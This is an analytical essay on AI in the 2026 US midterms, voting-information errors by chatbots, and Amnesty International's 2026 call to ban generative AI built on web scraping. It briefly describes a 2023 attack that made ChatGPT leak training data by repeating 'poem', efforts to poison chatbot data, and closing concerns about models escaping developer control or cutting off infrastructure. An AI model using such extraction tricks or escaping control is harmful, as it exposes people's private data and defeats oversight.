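AI-generated material was no longer scarce by the US midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. That ratio implies a 2024 total of about $60,000 at most. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 such ads by late October.

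The 2024 counts were out of date within two years, at least as a guide to volume. Campaigns and their allies did the spending, while many of the 2024 warnings had been about people making fakes anonymously.

AI-generated political ads do not seem to have worked very well. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Deepfakes therefore do not reliably defeat a candidate, though Talarico might have won by more without them.

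Chatbots also gave voters wrong information without anyone intending to deceive them, a problem the warning had not covered. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have made someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 32 per cent of the time when asked in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

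Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) also found errors among more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Chatbots did better at a different task in August, correctly debunking false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

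Chatbots' answers about elections have probably become more accurate since early 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of them inaccurate. However, the earlier and later tests used different questions and scoring. More people now rely on chatbots' answers. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

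### Why a small effect is hard to rule out

If a candidate loses by 2,000 votes out of 400,000, a fake recording that moved just over 1,000 voters to the winner would have decided the election by changing about one vote in 400. No opinion poll could detect a change that small, and nobody can rerun the election without the recording to see what happens.

Asking voters doesn't establish how much political deepfakes affect their choices. In one survey that Gilbert + Tobin mention, 48 per cent of Americans felt that deepfakes had influenced their choice. That is far more than any other evidence suggests, and mainly shows how poorly people judge what influences them. Comparing people who saw a fake with people who did not is little more reliable, since partisans tend to see the fakes that suit them.

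A randomised experiment avoids that problem, but it needs a very large sample to detect a small effect. The 1-point effect of covert persuasion came from 2,566 people who finished the study, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from minus 1.6 to plus 3.7 points. That range rules out an effect anywhere near 21 points but not one of 2 points, which would be enough to decide a close race. Counts of viral posts also leave out material that researchers never see, such as phone calls, private messages and conversations with chatbots.

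The finding of "no conclusive evidence" is thus a good reason to doubt predictions that AI would swing elections on a large scale. But it does little to rule out an effect on a single close contest, particularly a local one, where, as Stockwell points out, fewer fact-checkers are watching.

### Harm without a changed result

During the 2024 British campaign, people made deepfake pornography of women in politics. Many of the women said they felt distressed and "sick". Stockwell thinks more cases could discourage women from standing, though there is no figure yet for how many have been put off. Regardless of the election result, the deepfakes invaded these women's privacy and were a form of sexual harassment. The Turing Institute also concluded that deepfakes in the US campaign probably reinforced existing beliefs, "including discriminatory views of women".

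Distrust is harder to measure. Some Americans insisted that Biden's televised withdrawal from the presidential race was fake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, people accused a real Reform UK candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse.

The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* accepts that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true but argues that misuse of generative AI is eroding public trust in elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* suggests that alarm about AI could also erode that trust. The Reform candidate's experience fits the second argument better, because people were primed to look for a deepfake when there was none.

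On the evidence so far, critics are right that the alarm about AI's effect on election results was overstated. I don't think this refutes Callamard's argument, because human rights law protects the woman in the fake video as well as the outcome of the vote. But given that evidence, anyone proposing restrictions on speech should base the case on harms like hers rather than on claims that AI has stolen elections.

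Tactics have also changed. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts in 2025 to reduce turnout, financial scams using politicians' faces, and efforts to plant false material in the data that chatbots draw on. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, withdrawing from the race.

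### The rules governments adopted

When Callamard said in April 2024 that electoral regulation had "yet to catch up", some countries had already banned deepfakes in election campaigns. South Korea's ban, which covers the 90 days before a vote, took effect that January, and Brazil's electoral court issued its ban in February. Singapore followed in October with an election-period ban on manipulated content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. The Turing Institute was wary of such broad bans because of their effect on free speech.

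Her complaint was fair for most of the world, though. In March 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines asking the largest platforms to label deepfakes around elections, but the guidelines are not legally binding. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes was not due to apply until August 2026. In Britain, online campaign material must identify who is responsible for it, but in January 2025 no rule required a label disclosing AI alterations.

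The United States still had no federal law on AI in political advertising by the 2026 midterms. Many states had their own laws, most of which only required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, The American Prospect (2026) reported. California went further in 2024 and banned deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal court struck down the ban as a violation of free speech, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Most of the disclosure laws have not faced a challenge.

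They have not produced much disclosure, either. Two weeks before the midterms, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a study which found that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, the political scientists Franz and Ridout (2026) blame the patchwork of state laws, under which the same unlabelled video can be illegal in one state and lawful in the next.

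## Corporate power and the call for a ban, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Callamard criticised Big Tech mainly for its products and its lobbying. By April 2025, when Amnesty released its 2024/25 annual report, she was also worried about the close ties between the companies' owners and government. She criticised President Trump for giving technology billionaires prominent seats at his inauguration and Elon Musk unusual access to the federal administration.

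Amnesty also began to treat the companies' dominance as a human rights problem in its own right. In its 2025 briefing *Breaking up with Big Tech*, it asked governments to use competition law against the companies and to break them up if necessary.

### From market power to rights abuse

The argument starts from the idea that consent means little when people have no real alternative. Suppose a hairdresser finds most of her customers on Instagram, and they don't use similar services. She objects to Meta using her photographs to train AI, but leaving would cost her much of her income, so she stays and Meta keeps the photographs. If her customers also used several similar services, she could leave, and Meta would have a reason to change its terms.

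Those photographs can then help Meta dominate the next market. In early 2024 Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told investors and the public that Meta's platforms held hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos, and presented this as an advantage in generative AI.

Breaking up Meta might give the hairdresser another platform to use, but it would not stop the resulting companies from taking her photographs too. Midjourney and Stability AI are far smaller than Google or Meta, and Amnesty has since accused them of relying on the same kind of data collection.

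AI companies are not always more powerful than governments, either. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US government from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". More competition might only have made it easier for the Pentagon to find a supplier without such terms, whereas a law against mass surveillance would have applied to any supplier.

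### The 2026 briefing

In May 2026 Amnesty asked states to ban many of the best-known generative AI products. It made its case in the briefing *Unlawful by design*, which also appears on its Dutch section's website as *Violations in the Shell* (2026). Three years earlier it had been asking AI companies to carry out human rights due diligence.

Amnesty's spokesperson was Likhita Banerji, who heads its Algorithmic Accountability Lab and is the only person quoted in the press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*. Neither document mentions Callamard, so the call for a ban is Amnesty's institutional position, and it is unclear whether she has endorsed it by name.

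The researchers looked at the models behind ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Midjourney, Llama, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek. They compared published studies, news investigations and the companies' own documents with human rights standards, and reported no new tests of the models.

Their main subject is the "data pipeline", which begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. Developers filter the copies and use them to train a model, which produces new material that resembles them. Common Crawl, one of the largest public collections of such copies, had covered at least 60 million web domains over 12 years when OpenAI used it for GPT-3. Amnesty International cites reports that up to 60 per cent of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl.

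Google can use the crawling it already does for its search engine, and Meta has built its own crawler. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney rely on LAION-5B, a database of links and captions for at least 2.3 billion images. In December 2023, researchers found more than 1,000 images of child abuse in it.

Amnesty presents much less evidence about DeepSeek, and most of it concerns censorship. The chapter on scraping does not describe where DeepSeek's training data came from, which is a serious gap in a case for banning the product because of its data.

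### Does scraping pass the three-part test?

Suppose a man wrote about his depression on a public support forum in 2014, under his own name, and a crawler copied the page. He still has a claim to privacy, even though he published the post. The UN human rights office has said that "the public sharing of information does not render its substance unprotected". He shared the post with other patients and could hardly have expected it to be used to train a chatbot ten years later.

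The Covenant binds states, so the legal question is whether a government that allows this copying is protecting his privacy. Amnesty uses the three-part test to answer it.

The first question is whether the copying is legal. In the EU, the law most likely to permit it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. In its chapter on legal standards, Amnesty International accepts that legality may depend on consent, legitimate interest, the accuracy and security of the data, and whether people can exercise their data rights. But it bases its conclusion almost entirely on the lack of consent.

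The official action it cites does not justify calling bulk scraping of public pages unlawful as though courts had already decided the question. Italy's data protection agency formally accused OpenAI in January 2024 of violating the GDPR, and Poland's opened an investigation, but neither step is a court ruling. According to Amnesty, OpenAI argued that the public interest justified its use of the data without consent. A Munich court did rule against OpenAI, but over copyright in song lyrics, which is a different right from data protection and has different owners.

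Amnesty stresses that companies scrape for profit, which would not be enough on its own to count as a legitimate aim. A developer would probably answer that its model helps people find information, and that finding information is also a human right. Amnesty does not consider this answer when it applies the test.

On necessity, Amnesty mainly argues that companies have alternatives, especially small language models, which have fewer parameters (the values adjusted in training) and often use specialised data. A hospital could train one on licensed medical texts to summarise research, without needing the man's forum post.

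But Amnesty also says most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping". If so, the small model can replace the large one only for someone who wants the narrower service. A small model may also depend on scraping, because a developer can train it on scraped pages or on the output of a larger model trained on them. A better alternative would be to keep the large model, remove names and health information before training, and delete people's data on request.

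OpenAI told Amnesty in a letter of 15 April 2026 that it excludes sources that "aggregate large amounts of personal data" and trains its models not to answer requests for private information. Amnesty replied in the briefing that it had not verified these claims and that they did not directly affect its findings. Its caution about verification is fair, and excluding large collections of personal data would still leave many individual posts. But it is hard to accept that the claims don't directly affect the findings, because Amnesty defines unlawful web scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", so whether the ban covers OpenAI should depend on whether its protections work.

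The press release adds to the confusion by defining unlawful scraping as "the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web", without mentioning protection. Under that definition, even a developer that removed all personal data would be acting unlawfully.

Amnesty argues that scraping is also disproportionate by comparing it to facial recognition, which it already wants banned, since both rely on data about huge numbers of people collected without their consent. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a facial recognition database exists to identify the people in it, while a chatbot's developer usually has no interest in the people whose data it scrapes. The chatbot may still expose them, though. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training material by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

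The privacy argument is strong against a developer that copies everything, keeps its sources secret and offers no way to have data removed. Amnesty notes that the opt-outs Google and Meta offer do not cover data already scraped. The argument is much weaker against a developer that can prove it filters out personal data, if any can.

### Harms that a scraping ban might not fix

Amnesty's evidence of discrimination is good, but not all of it is about scraping. When Australian researchers asked DALL-E for pictures of pharmacists, about 30 per cent of the people in the images were women and none had dark skin, although women make up 64 per cent of the country's pharmacists. A model trained on licensed stock photographs might well produce the same result.

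The best evidence of a link to scale is a 2023 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. It found that hateful content in image datasets increased as the datasets grew, and that models trained on the larger datasets made more racist classifications. This supports Amnesty's objection to indiscriminate collection, though careful filtering of a large dataset might also help.

DeepSeek's model R1 refused to discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. Amnesty International rightly treats this as a threat to freedom of expression. It calls the practice "censorship tuning", which means adjusting a model to fit a political position, and a company could do this even to a model trained entirely on licensed books.

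Amnesty's claim about freedom of thought is its most ambitious and least secure. Unlike privacy, this right is absolute, so a violation cannot be justified under the three-part test. Amnesty argues that a chatbot's predictive suggestions could manipulate people's beliefs and "may constitute coercion". It cites research suggesting that repeated exposure to false information entrenches belief in it, and that suggested text can change a writer's views. But newspapers and advertisements also influence people without coercing them, and even the covert chatbot persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect. To support its claim, Amnesty would need evidence of much stronger effects, or of a company exploiting people who depend on its product.

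Amnesty reports that Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 48 per cent between 2019 and its 2024 report, and Microsoft's by 29 per cent between 2020 and 2024. These figures cover all of each company's operations, and the companies attribute the growth to data centres and supply chains, not to generative AI alone. People in Cerrillos, Chile, and Querétaro, Mexico, have resisted new data centres during droughts. Arizona reportedly approved an 8 per cent increase in electricity production to support data centres while rejecting plans to bring power to parts of the Navajo Nation.

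A data centre uses the same water whether or not the people in its training data consented. Amnesty accordingly asks for separate environmental assessments.

Amnesty wrote to ten companies and five replied. Microsoft said an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI, and Amazon said its Querétaro data centres would not need a continuous supply of cooling water. Intel said it might not control every use of its technology. Meta said it did not have time to answer each point and sent links to its published policies. OpenAI's letter was the only reply that Amnesty reports as describing specific limits on personal data in training. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and the software company VMware had not replied when Amnesty published.

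### What the ban would cover

Amnesty wants states to prohibit "standalone" systems, which are products sold solely for their generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, if they are built on unlawful web scraping. Its conclusion also includes systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", though the first recommendation to states mentions only scraping. Two UN experts on racism had already suggested prohibition as an option for some AI systems, in 2020 and 2024.

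One objection is that the evidence is old, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and a ban in 2026 would apply to its successors. Amnesty International admits that the make-up of GPT-5's training data is unavailable but considers it "highly likely" that newer models build on the same kind of collections. It also argues that where developers hide their sources and have no process for excluding personal data, states should treat the scraping as unlawful. This makes sense as a way to stop companies from benefiting from secrecy. But Amnesty's second recommendation, a law requiring companies to disclose how they collect training data, would supply the missing evidence, and a government could reasonably pass that law first.

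The exemption for larger products is harder to defend. Under Amnesty's definition, a state would ban a chatbot but permit a word processor with an optional AI writing feature, even if both used the same model. The man on the forum would have lost just as much privacy either way. Amnesty does not explain the exemption, though it separately tells companies to stop scraping personal data without consent for any AI training.

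The exemption would also help the companies whose power Amnesty wants to reduce. Microsoft and Google could keep generative AI in their office software, while a start-up whose only product is a chatbot would have to close. JURIST's *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems* described the demand as a ban on the data collection systems themselves. Such a ban would be fairer because it would apply to every company that collects the data, whatever it sells.

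A ban would also restrict the right to receive information, which is part of the right to freedom of expression. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to understand a tenancy agreement in a second language would lose a tool they rely on. A government would therefore have to show that the ban was necessary and proportionate, and that fines, compulsory filtering or an order to retrain a model would not be enough. Amnesty does not apply this test to its own proposal. The closest it comes is to say that developers could build useful AI without unlawful scraping, but it does not say how long that would take or what people should use in the meantime.

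It also doesn't explain how a state would withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, such as Llama. It discusses open-source models mainly in terms of who is liable.

Some people support the ban because of a different grievance. The Freelance told freelance journalists in *Amnesty International denounces 'AI' breaches of human rights* that the first two recommendations to states "align very closely with our interests". Journalists whose articles are in training data may want payment more than privacy, and a licence fee would satisfy them without helping the man on the forum.

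### Losing control of advanced AI

Some campaigners want to stop the most capable models, regardless of where their data came from. By October 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium on "frontier AI", according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The Nigerian group MRA joined the call with other members of IFEX, a network that defends freedom of expression (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). It is unclear whether Amnesty or Callamard signed.

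The same month, 80 organisations and experts endorsed MAP-AI's letter *Centering human rights in AI governance*. One of the two bodies behind the letter is the Global Network Initiative, which Callamard criticised in 2019.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has brought together the concerns about corporate power and control. In September 2026 he wrote to governments and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). At a summit in Geneva on 19 November he said that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and that a select few were governing the technology in "an almost mediaeval way". *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) also reports his warning that AI might soon be able to cut off a whole country's critical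 infrastructure, "either on its own or in the wrong hands".

Human rights law already covers part of that danger. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. If a government knew that an AI system could cut off power to hospitals and let a company release it unchecked, it would struggle to show that it had met this duty. Human rights law also supports Türk's demand for public participation. When people discuss the chance that AI will cause civilisation to collapse, he asked, "who decides what chances we take?"

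Amnesty's proposed ban would do little about this danger, because whether it applies depends on how a developer obtained its data. A company could train a very powerful model on licensed text and computer-generated exercises, respect everyone's privacy and still be unable to control it. Amnesty's proposed human rights impact assessments would be more useful, since they would examine a system's effects before deployment. But a model could also escape its developer's control earlier, during training or testing.

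Human rights law also relies heavily on remedies, such as compensation for someone whose private data a chatbot revealed, and these would do little after an irreversible catastrophe. The test of necessity is easier to apply when there are past cases to study, as with spyware or facial recognition. The test gives a government little guidance on how small a chance of disaster would justify stopping research, or which measurements of a model's abilities should trigger a halt. Those decisions need technical standards that Amnesty's briefing does not attempt to provide.

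Reducing corporate power could make AI harder to control. If governments broke up the largest developers and the new companies raced each other, regulators would have more laboratories to inspect, and each would have more reason to hurry. Türk complained both that a few men control AI and that the world has "no common rules to pace or steer" it. Competition law might help with the first complaint, but resolving the second would require rules that bind every developer.
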